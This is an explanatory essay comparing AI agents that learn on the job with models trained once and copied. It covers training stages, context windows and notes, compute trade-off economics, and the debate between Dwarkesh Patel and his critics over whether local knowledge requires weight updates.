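# AI agents that learn on the job versus agents trained once and copied

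## How AI models are trained, frozen and copied, and what counts as learning on the job

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task in many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as searching files, running code or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. A company trains the underlying model at great cost, stops changing it, and then runs as many copies as customers will pay for. By contrast, a human worker such as a new accountant arrives with a general education and spends months or years becoming useful to a particular firm, mostly by doing the job.

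People disagree about whether agents need something similar before they can outperform humans. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, quotes both sides. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever see the lack of such learning as a major bottleneck, while the researcher Nathan Lambert and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expect models to get very far without it. Part of the disagreement is over what "learning" means, and resolving that part requires a few facts about how developers make these models.

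### From random numbers to a release

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers that each set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with more text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports that the training corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

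The later stages of training are easiest to follow in models whose makers publish everything, such as the family of six described in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Mid-training follows pre-training and works the same way on more specialised text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that several leading coding models train on hundreds of billions of tokens at this stage, many of them from long records of the kind that agents produce.

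The next stage is post-training, in which the K2-Horizon team relied on reinforcement learning for its model with 375 billion weights. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. When a program can grade the attempts, for instance by running tests on code, this is called reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The team trained separate experts for search, tool use, scientific reasoning and other areas, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers.

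The weights change at every one of these steps. Anyone can check this for *K2-Horizon*, because the team released saved copies of the weights from each stage, and subtracting one copy from the next shows how that stage changed them. After the final copy, the weights no longer change, and the model is called frozen. The team also offers quantized builds, which store the weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. Quantization alters the numbers, but not in response to new experience, so the model still counts as frozen.

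### A thousand instances, one set of weights

Inference means running a finished model. The model uses its weights to turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token, the software draws one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. This process reads the weights but never changes them, so a thousand instances (running copies) of a frozen model all use the same weights. Together, the instances form a fleet. Two products can also share weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Claude Mythos 5 (for vetted partners) and Claude Fable 5 (for everyone else) have the same weights but different safeguards.

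Instances of the same model still behave differently, partly because the software picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, but mostly because each instance has different text in its context. *Continual Learning in Token Space* even describes two instances with different contexts as potentially different agents, with different knowledge and personalities.

Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and calls it a "working memory". The company's current models have context windows of up to a million tokens. The software stores intermediate results from earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which grows with the context, so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the text for every new token.

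Suppose a bookkeeping agent files a supplier's invoices under the wrong account and a supervisor types a correction. The correction is now in the context window, where it influences everything the model generates afterwards, and the agent files the remaining invoices correctly. This is in-context learning, which is improvement within a session that comes from what is in the context window, with no change to the weights. The next session starts with the same weights but without the correction, so the agent repeats the mistake unless somebody saved the correction. Criticism doesn't change the weights, and neither does praise, as Transformer points out. This is a useful safeguard, because users could otherwise talk a model into almost anything.

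An agent can also lose a lesson mid-session. When the context window fills up, many systems use compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. If the summary leaves out the supervisor's correction, the agent can no longer use it.

### Where a lesson can last

Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, which introduces a series of posts on the safety of such agents, gives a more demanding definition, in which an effective continual learner undergoes lasting updates constantly while in use, learns efficiently from them, and avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something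 new. Neither definition specifies where in the system the improvement must be stored. Transformer uses a stricter definition that counts only changes to the weights as learning and everything else as a workaround.

The drawback of the strict usage is that it settles by definition a question that people could settle by measurement. In the broader usage, continual learning means any lasting improvement from experience after release, and which mechanism produces it is a separate question. There are three main places to keep what an agent has learned.

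Of the three places an agent can store a lesson, the context window is the most short-lived. It can still matter a great deal when a session runs for weeks, and *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* counts effective learning in very long contexts as a weaker form of continual learning. Notes in files or a database survive the session, but they affect the agent only when the software retrieves them. The software usually loads them into the context window, though *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that retrieves records of past attempts and uses them to adjust the model's output probabilities directly. A lesson stored in the third place, the model's weights, takes up no space in the context window and is available to every instance that loads the new weights.

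However, changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the improvement lasts. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model edited its own weights and, in the best case, raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The experiment is therefore an example of self-modification but not continual learning, and nobody has yet replicated the result.

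### What continual learning is easily mistaken for

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) proposes a way of scoring that works for all three stores. A system goes through a series of stages, each with its own tasks. Write $R_{i,j}$ for its score on the tasks of stage $j$ after it has been through stage $i$, and $R_{0,j}$ for its score before any of this experience. Then

$$R_{k-1,k} - R_{0,k}$$

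is what the earlier stages did for stage $k$ before the system had any practice on stage $k$ itself. This is one form of learning gain, a system's score with earlier experience minus its score on the same task without it. A second difference, $R_{K,k} - R_{k,k}$, compares the score on stage $k$ at the very end, after all $K$ stages, with the score just after stage $k$. If it is negative, the system has forgotten something.

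High ability on the first attempt is the term $R_{0,k}$, and it can be large while the learning gain is nil. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran two frozen models through 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks, so its success rate can't have been above about 13%, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24.8% of the time. With a notes store and a correction after each failure, Mistral's rate rose to 2.6 times its baseline and Sonnet's to 39.7%, or 1.6 times. So the weaker model gained more in proportion. (The authors' company makes the notes system. The trials also repeated the same tasks after the correct actions had gone into the notes, so some of the gain is probably recall of answers and not skill.)

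Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. It does not determine whether the improvement lasts. The bookkeeping agent corrected its behavior after a single sentence of feedback but retained nothing. Pre-training takes trillions of tokens, but the changes it makes to the weights last.

When a developer trains a new model on a bigger and better corpus, the customer's agent improves suddenly, but not because of the months the old agent spent on that customer's accounts. The nearest human equivalent is replacing an employee with a more talented one.

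### Three hard cases

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins each session with a fresh context window, into which the software loads the user's instructions and an index of notes the agent made in earlier sessions. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that index load automatically, and the agent's notes stay on one machine. The publication Transformer compares this kind of setup to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly, but an agent that does its job better in March because of what it wrote in February has improved lastingly from experience, so it meets the broad definition of learning on the job. The improvement is stored in the notes, so deleting them returns the agent to where it was at release, and giving them to another instance passes on the benefit. Tablan and colleagues swapped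 notes between two models, and each did better with the other's notes than with none, Mistral by 22 percentage points and Sonnet by 7.

A model is harder to classify if its developer replaces it every month with a successor trained on its work records. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic does this with successful Claude Code sessions. The essay argues that monthly retraining improves the "world model", or general knowledge of how things work, but leaves out the "world state", the running record of the current situation, which exists only in the key-value cache. It concludes that such agents could never fully automate jobs, but it offers no measurements, and written notes might preserve much of that record.

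Still, this differs from ordinary succession because the new weights come from experience on the job. The fleet learns in its weights, with a delay of up to a month plus training time, but no individual agent does. Letta's *Continual Learning*, from a company that builds agents with memory, makes the same distinction about the code editor Cursor, whose tab-completion model improves from user feedback for everyone at once, not for any single agent. The result for the bookkeeping firm depends on whether its supervisor's correction gets into the training data and still has an effect alongside everyone else's.

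*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a robotics version called Learning While Deploying, in which each round of experience from a fleet of robots is used to update one shared model, which is then sent back to the robots. The survey argues that to show continual learning, researchers have to follow the same evolving system through successive tasks and retest its earlier abilities. Adapting fresh copies separately from one starting point shows only local adaptation. As the retraining interval shortens from a month to a day or an hour, retraining gradually becomes a running weight update after release, which is a change to a deployed model's weights made from its experience in use.

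The last case is a model that solves a new task on the first try. This isn't continual learning, since the model had no earlier experience on the job to learn from, and if its first score is already perfect, the learning gain can't be above zero. The employer may not care whether the model learned on the job. Lampinen, who thinks continual learning is very important, grants that it is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal. But the case is clear-cut only when the task supplies all the information the model needs. A model can't know from earlier training what a client said on the phone last Tuesday. That information has to reach it through the context window, the notes or new weights.

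### The two routes as claims

The trained-once route rests on the claim that frozen models with enough advance training, long context windows and written notes can outperform experienced people, even in jobs that take people years to master. The learning-on-the-job route rests on the claim that, in at least some jobs, an agent will fall short of experienced people until its weights change through the work itself, however much the developer trains it in advance and however good its notes are. Because the two routes differ in whether the weights change on the job, an agent that learns only by keeping notes belongs to the trained-once route, even though it learns continually in the broad sense.

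Either claim could turn out false, and which one holds may well differ from job to job. If frozen agents beat ten-year veterans at a job full of unwritten, local knowledge, that job doesn't need weight updates. The trained-once claim fails for a job if frozen agents with ample notes level off below the veterans, while otherwise identical agents with weight updates go on to pass them. Even where notes would be enough, a company might update weights because it is cheaper.

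Real systems can also combine the two. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats optimized context as a fast store for task-specific lessons and the weights as a slow store for general reasoning, and trains both. On reasoning tasks, this was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the weights alone, with less forgetting. Lampinen sketches another hybrid, in which an agent writes notes, retrieves them when needed, and later has them trained into its weights. In such systems, it is hard to tell which store produced an improvement. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) recommends a comparison that would help, in which a system with explicit memory, such as a notes store, gets the same evidence as the system with weight updates. The results would include each system's resource use and response speed as well as its performance.

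## What copying a trained model gains, and where the gain stops

A developer that trains a model once can run as many copies as its chips allow, so it can justify spending far more on training than anyone could spend on educating one person. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu quantified this advantage in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They note that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while running one copy takes only a few dozen. Their main result is that a developer with twice the computing power can get roughly four times as much work out of it.

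### Why twice the chips can do four times the work

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs. Let $T$ be the compute a developer uses to train a model, $I$ the compute it uses for inference, and $f(T, I)$ the resulting output, such as the number of invoices the fleet processes to a given standard.

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that output grows in proportion to the number of instances, because twice as many copies of the same model can do twice as much work:

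$$f(T, I) = g(T) \cdot I$$

Here $g(T)$ is the output per unit of inference compute, which depends on how much training the model has had. They also assume that training and inference can stand in for each other. A developer can save on training by letting the model reason at greater length, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best one. It can save on inference by training a small model for longer than its size would normally warrant, or by training it on the outputs of a larger model, a method known as distillation. In symbols, for any factor $x$,

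$$f(T, I) = f(T/x,\; I \cdot x^c)$$

so a tenfold cut in training compute leaves output unchanged if inference compute rises by a factor of $10^c$. Since this holds for any $x$, it holds for $x = T$, and the rest is substitution:

$$f(T, I) = f(1,\; I \cdot T^c) = g(1) \cdot I \cdot T^c$$

As $g(1)$ is a constant, output is proportional to $I \cdot T^c$. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by $2 \cdot 2^c = 2^{1+c}$, which is four if $c = 1$. The analysis illustrates this with four imaginary models:

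| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute (FLOP) | Output relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | 1 |
| B | $10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | 2 |
| C | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | 2 |
| D | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | 4 |

Human economies can also more than double their output when people and capital double, because some of the extra people do research and find better techniques. AI workers would benefit from research too, but the gain in the table is in addition to that benefit. Human workers can't get this additional gain because nobody can copy a trained person.

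The size of the gain depends on $c$. The estimate of about 1 goes back to Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). Their rule of thumb was that each technique saves about a factor of ten in training or inference while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* drops the "somewhat more than" for simplicity. The omission matters a little here, because a developer who adds training to save inference gets slightly less than an even exchange. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 3.5 at $c = 0.8$ and by 2.8 at $c = 0.5$, and it more than doubles output at any $c$ above zero.

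A later check uses reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two levels of training compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The model with a tenth of the training compute needs 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the other reaches with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, which would make $c$ about 1.2 if every token took the same compute. A model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token, so the true $c$ is probably lower.

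### Where the exchange breaks down

Developers can trade training for inference only over a limited range, usually a few factors of ten even when they combine techniques. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this range is enough for increasing returns, as long as the exchange works whenever the ratio $T/I$ lies between two fixed bounds, $k_1$ and $k_2$.

To see why, let $h^{1+c} = k_2/k_1$. (The published text has $h = (k_2/k_1)^{1+c}$, but the argument only works with the exponent inverted.) Suppose a developer starts with the most training-heavy mix that the bounds allow, then cuts training by a factor of $h$ and adds inference to keep output constant. This moves the ratio from $k_2$ to $k_1$. The developer then shuts down instances until the ratio is back at $k_2$. Both kinds of compute are now lower by a factor of $h$, and output is lower by a factor of $h^{1+c}$. Growth follows the same steps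 in reverse. If $c = 1$ and the bounds are a factor of 100 apart, ten times the compute of both kinds gives 100 times the output, and the developer can then repeat the process.

Output can't grow faster than the number of chips forever, because every product takes some minimum amount of compute. Generating a token, for example, takes at least about one FLOP, and the compute available per token would eventually fall below that. So for any task there must be a level of training beyond which more training no longer helps, and increasing returns last for only a limited number of doublings of compute.

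Text models are very far from the one-FLOP floor. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At $c = 1$, each doubling of both kinds of compute halves the FLOP needed per token, so reaching the floor would take more than 36 doublings. Practical limits surely come sooner. Once a bookkeeping agent closes the monthly accounts correctly and cheaply, more training can't improve it much.

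### An economy of copies

The same formula gives a striking result when the output is computer chips. In Erdil and Besiroglu's toy economy, $K$ is the stock of chips, a fraction $q$ of them does training, and the rest runs AI workers that make more chips:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (1-q) \cdot K \cdot T^c \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = q \cdot K$$

If training made no difference ($c = 0$), this economy would grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. With $c$ above zero, more chips mean more training, which makes each chip more productive, so growth speeds up. The equations have an exact solution for $c = 1$, $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and a start at $K = T = 1$. In that solution, the first doubling of the chip stock takes 1.05 units of time, the next three take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30, and the stock becomes infinite at $t = \pi$.

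No real economy does that, and Erdil and Besiroglu say that many of their assumptions are unrealistic. In their toy economy, chips never wear out, everything is reinvested, and output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. The basic formula also holds prices fixed, but a large new supply of cheap bookkeeping would lower its price. The toy economy shows that copying tends to speed up growth if AI can already do the work, but not whether a frozen model can learn that work.

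*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how many human workers GPT-5 could match in 2025, when it was generating around 19 trillion tokens a day. Humans think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure GPT-5's output equalled 80 million workers. A second estimate uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two estimates, Epoch AI arrived at about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that the model could already do. On those tasks, an hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10, against $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

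Running more copies still takes chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is also growing quickly. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that capacity for running agents was growing 4.6 times a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute. The number of possible copies has therefore been growing faster than the chip stock, though this comparison comes from chip sales and an index of inference performance and doesn't test the $I \cdot T^c$ formula.

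### How many jobs share the skill?

In the formula, training compute raises the output of every instance. That is roughly right for general abilities such as reading a contract or writing code. But if a developer trains a model on how one firm categorizes its invoices, only the instances at that firm benefit.

The formula can be extended to allow for this. Let $T_s$ be the training compute that improves only skill $s$, and $I_s$ the inference compute of the instances that use the skill. If the formula holds for each skill separately, output is proportional to $I_s \cdot T_s^c$. With $c = 1$, one more unit of training adds output in proportion to $I_s$, so it is worth a thousand times more if a thousand times as many instances use the skill.

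An example with invented numbers makes the point in dollars. Suppose it costs $100 million to train a skill into a model and $50,000 to teach it to one person. The two routes cost the same at

$$\frac{\$100{,}000{,}000}{\$50{,}000} = 2{,}000 \text{ jobs}$$

Copying a trained model is cheaper than teaching people when more than 2,000 jobs share the skill. At 200,000 jobs, training the model costs $500 per job, a hundredth of the cost of teaching a person.

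Some knowledge may matter for only 20 jobs at one firm, such as which suppliers send duplicate invoices and how the finance director wants disputed bills handled. Teaching it to 20 people costs $1 million. Putting it into the model still costs $100 million, or $5 million per job, which is a hundred times as much as teaching people.

If each worker is replaced once while the skill is still useful, the firm has to teach two people per job and the break-even point drops to 1,000 jobs. If the developer has to spend half the sum again to get the skill into a successor model, it rises to 3,000. Agents also cost less per hour than people, but the saving is too small to justify the training for only a few jobs. With the least favourable of Epoch AI's debugging figures, $10 an hour for the agent and $50 for the person, an agent saves $80,000 a year in a job of 2,000 hours. Twenty such jobs would take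 more than 60 years to repay $100 million.

The $100 million is the assumption that matters most. A firm with 20 bookkeepers would not pay for a frontier training run to teach a model its filing rules. It would write the rules down and load them into the context window, which might cost a few thousand dollars, or pay for a small add-on to the weights. The most popular kind of add-on, according to Transformer, is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of new ones that takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. According to the same article, this works for small changes but not for large new skills. The example therefore shows that advance training is the wrong way to supply local knowledge. A frozen model can still use such knowledge, but it has to rely on notes and context for it.

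Developers' purchases fit this arithmetic. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. An enormous number of jobs use those skills. Patel takes the spending as a sign that human-like learners are not close, because all this advance training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job.

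"Pointless" seems too strong. Even an agent that learned very well on the job would be more useful on its first day if it already knew Excel, and the developer would only have to pay to teach it once. People who learn well on the job still go to school first. Patel's point is stronger for skills that few jobs share, because the developer can't spread the cost over a large market.

Most jobs require both widely shared knowledge and knowledge that few people have. Hundreds of thousands of accountants use the same rules of double-entry bookkeeping, perhaps 20 people use one firm's chart of accounts, and one person may know why a particular client always pays late. The case for copying is very strong for the bookkeeping rules and weakens as fewer people share the knowledge.

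### Successors instead of learning

A frozen model also goes out of date, and the copying approach deals with this by replacing it. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released in 2026 by 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. Many were smaller or specialised versions, so the intervals between one company's releases are more informative. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, versions of GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, with one to three months between each version and the next.

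Each new model can give customers a better agent at a lower price. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest, reports OpenAI's own figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work. OpenAI also charges 20% less for the newer model's input and output tokens.

A model's knowledge gets more out of date than the gap between releases suggests, though. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, so the model's knowledge was already about five months old at release. If a successor with fresh training data takes another three months, the gap grows to eight. A customer who stays with Fable 5.2 until November 2027, the earliest Anthropic plans to retire it, will then have a model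 whose built-in knowledge is 17 months old. Web search can fill in public events, but not what happened inside the firm.

Developers can also train a model's successors on records of its use, as in the monthly retraining that *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* criticises. Even that essay acknowledges that this might produce "very powerful coding agents". Coding suits this approach because millions of people share the skill and programs can check much of the work.

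Developers also don't have to start over for each update. They can continue training from the existing weights and mix in some older data to limit forgetting, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Transformer, which describes updating a model as retraining it on everything it has already learned plus the new material. Mid-training already works on the same principle. A new version number is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model is new.

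### Why developers don't train one model for ten years

Epoch AI argues that a training run can be too long to be worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and will overtake the early starter. So although a developer could in principle keep a model in training until it had mastered every trade, and only then release it, that would be a bad plan.

The basic version of the argument takes a few lines. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline $D$, and buys its chips when training starts, at time $S$. The compute that a dollar buys grows exponentially at rate $g$. By the deadline, each dollar has then delivered an amount of computation proportional to

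$$(D - S) \cdot e^{gS}$$

Starting later increases the second factor and decreases the first. Setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives a best length of $D - S = 1/g$. Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, so their growth rate is added to $g$. Epoch AI's updated estimate is that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. That makes $g = \ln 1.35 + \ln 3 \approx 1.40$, so the longest worthwhile run is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

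*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 post from a mentorship programme in which Epoch AI took part, tested an earlier version of the argument against 95 training runs. The average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years old, which roughly halved the compute per dollar, whereas developers who weighed better chips against longer runs should have been using new ones. Longer runs also didn't tend to use worse chips, though the trade-off predicts that they would. Researchers connected with the open-source group EleutherAI said they didn't plan this way, partly because new chips arrive in jumps that are hard to forecast. The post also notes that a developer can keep using or rent out its chips after a run ends, so buying them late wastes less money than in the model.

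The post concludes, with more than 95% confidence, that the model doesn't describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs. The evidence against the model's ceiling on run length is weaker, because the longest run in the data lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest of the model's limits, 5.4 months. A ceiling of under about a year is therefore plausible, but the precise figure of 8.6 months deserves little weight.

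If the ceiling is roughly right, even the "trained-once" route means training repeatedly. Agents that learn on the job would also become outdated. After three years of adapting its weights to one firm, an agent would still have a three-year-old design, and the firm would want to move what the agent had learned into a newer model. This is easier if the lessons are in notes rather than in weights.

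### Lambert's case, and the problem of local knowledge

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI made the general case for this route in his 2025 essay *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He accepts Patel's complaint that language models don't improve at a job the way an employee does, but thinks this matters little for the progress of AI. In his analogy, developers already have the Wright brothers' aeroplane and are trying to turn it into a Boeing 737 as fast as they can, rather than still trying to build a bird.

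Lambert's reason is that human work takes a lot of context and quick thinking, and that models are getting better at both. He writes that they already pick up subtle context very fast, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far more useful to him. He expected this to "start to appear magical" with the models of the following 18 months, a period ending by mid-2027. He expects AI systems to learn continually, but not in the way people do. He thinks developers only need to keep scaling to get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

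A reader commenting on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, points out that his "memory" is closer to in-context learning than to changes in the weights. Lambert predicts that context and memory features will be enough, so he isn't denying that agents need continual learning in the broad sense.

His claim could also hold if agents never match an experienced employee. He doesn't think AGI requires drop-in replacements for human workers, and he thinks they may not even be what people want to build. Zvi Mowshowitz, as quoted by Transformer, similarly holds that models stuck at roughly their current level without continual learning would still have "a transformational impact". Both could be right, and agents trained once and copied could still fall short in jobs that depend on years of local experience.

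Successor models handle local knowledge poorly because they arrive too slowly and are the same for everyone. If a supervisor tells the bookkeeping agent on Tuesday that a supplier has changed its payment terms, the agent needs to use that information on Wednesday. A successor trained on the firm's records might have it in its weights half a year later, but the terms may have changed again by then. The developer may also never get the records, since many firms won't share their accounts for training.

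Faster releases would shorten the delay, but every firm would still get the same model. One firm books freight as part of the cost of its goods, and another books it as overhead. No single habit suits both, however often the developer retrains the model they share. Each instance needs information from outside the shared weights about which firm it works for and how that firm does things. Separate weights for each firm would solve this, but then the developer could no longer spread the cost of training them over thousands of customers.

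*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay about combining notes with regular new models, offers the best answer to this objection. It distinguishes having the right information from being intelligent enough to use it. Notes and documentation supply information straight away, while gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models. In the essay's example, a model has a context window of a million tokens, a task uses about half of it, and each task adds about 1,000 tokens of notes. The other half of the window can hold notes from 500 tasks. At two tasks per working day, that is about a year's work, several times the current interval between model releases.

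This works for the payment terms and the freight, since each fits in a sentence. It works less well for an experienced bookkeeper's sense that a set of accounts looks wrong, if she can't say why. A successor model might learn that sense from thousands of firms' accounts if it is much the same everywhere, but if it depends on one firm's habits, neither the notes nor the next release will supply it.

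## The argument that some skills can only be learned on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they pick up things like the experienced bookkeeper's hunch as they go. He first made this argument in June 2025 in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to clean up interview transcripts, choose clips to post and write essays with him, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, but the models didn't get any better.

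Patel developed the argument in December 2025 and again in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Put together, the three essays argue roughly as follows:

1. Most jobs need local knowledge, about one firm, one client or one week, that no training set holds.
2. For many skills, developers can't build a simulation in which an agent could practise thousands of times from an identical start.
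3. Real attempts at those skills are few and slow, and their results are ambiguous.
4. So an agent that masters such jobs must be able to learn from little data.

The fourth step doesn't specify where the agent stores what it learns. Patel wants the agent to store lessons in its weights, because he thinks a key-value cache can't keep growing with every new user, but someone could accept all four steps and still have the agent rely on context and notes. He also claims that today's models need about a million times more data than people do, and much of the argument's strength depends on that number.

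### What local knowledge is worth

Patel's best example of the first premise comes from a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth hiring. Nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for that lab's next small task. He estimates that a worker does about a hundred things a day that require judgment and knowledge gained on the job, and that these tasks change from day to day.

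In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) quantified how much such knowledge helps people. They define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For instance, a maintainer of a software package can guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. The team took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared how long its maintainers and outside contractors needed for them. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average.

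| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 | ready to merge |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | needed changes first |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 14 | ready to merge, on a slightly different task |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 19 | good enough to merge, with small flaws |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The range comes from only four issues, because the study gives no contractor times for the others. Only two of the four contractors produced a usable solution to exactly the same task. Three of the maintainer times are five minutes, so an error of a minute or two would change those ratios a lot. Across all four issues, the contractors took 356 minutes and the maintainers took 35, so the contractors took about ten times as long overall.

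Some of that difference arose because the contractors often lacked general knowledge of tools and methods, as well as local knowledge. One question was what DVC is (it is a publicly available program for managing data), and another was about bootstrapping, a standard statistical method. A language model can explain both. Local knowledge alone therefore probably accounts for less than a tenfold difference, although the contractor on issue 8 would have needed even longer to finish the job.

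The team also ran three models from 2024 on the issues, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed it in about 30 attempts. They knew the tools but seemed to get lost in the codebase. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are mostly of historical interest. The human comparison isn't out of date, but nobody gave the contractors a good written account of what the maintainers knew, which is the condition that would matter most here. If such an account had cut the time from 81 minutes to 10, that would have shown that the knowledge was both valuable and easy to put in notes.

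Zvi Mowshowitz thinks better notes and tools would fix the problems in most of Patel's own examples. His reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, attributes them to a "Skill Issue", gamers' slang that here means a lack of skill at using the models. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites a few paragraphs himself and shows them to it. Its suggestions are then good, but he has to start over in the next session. Mowshowitz suggests saving a collection of such rewrites and loading it every time. Patel also complains that Claude Code sometimes undoes an optimization after compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, because the summary left out the reason for the optimization. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do, though he says he doesn't know whether this works yet.

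Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees about the podcast tasks. In a response that Mowshowitz reprints, he guesses that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve them, and that companies just haven't made this an easy feature. He adds that something else limited agents on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, they couldn't match a programmer who had three hours, which he attributed to their being bad at acting as agents or generally confused.

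These replies seem right about Patel's examples, since a writer's style is one of the easiest things to convey by example and Patel had already produced the examples. They are less convincing about his editors, who worked out for themselves what was worth noticing, because a saved collection of rewrites helps only if somebody knows what to put in it.

Patel compares this to a saxophone lesson in which each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the next has to play from written notes on what went wrong, which is not a way any child would learn. Mowshowitz isn't so sure it would fail for a model, which can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, write its own tools, and come back in exactly the same state as often as the teacher likes. He is confident that he could program a robot to play the saxophone, given enough work. That would show that a great deal of engineering can replace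 practice for one skill, but Patel's complaint in the macrophage example was that nobody will do that much engineering for each small part of a job.

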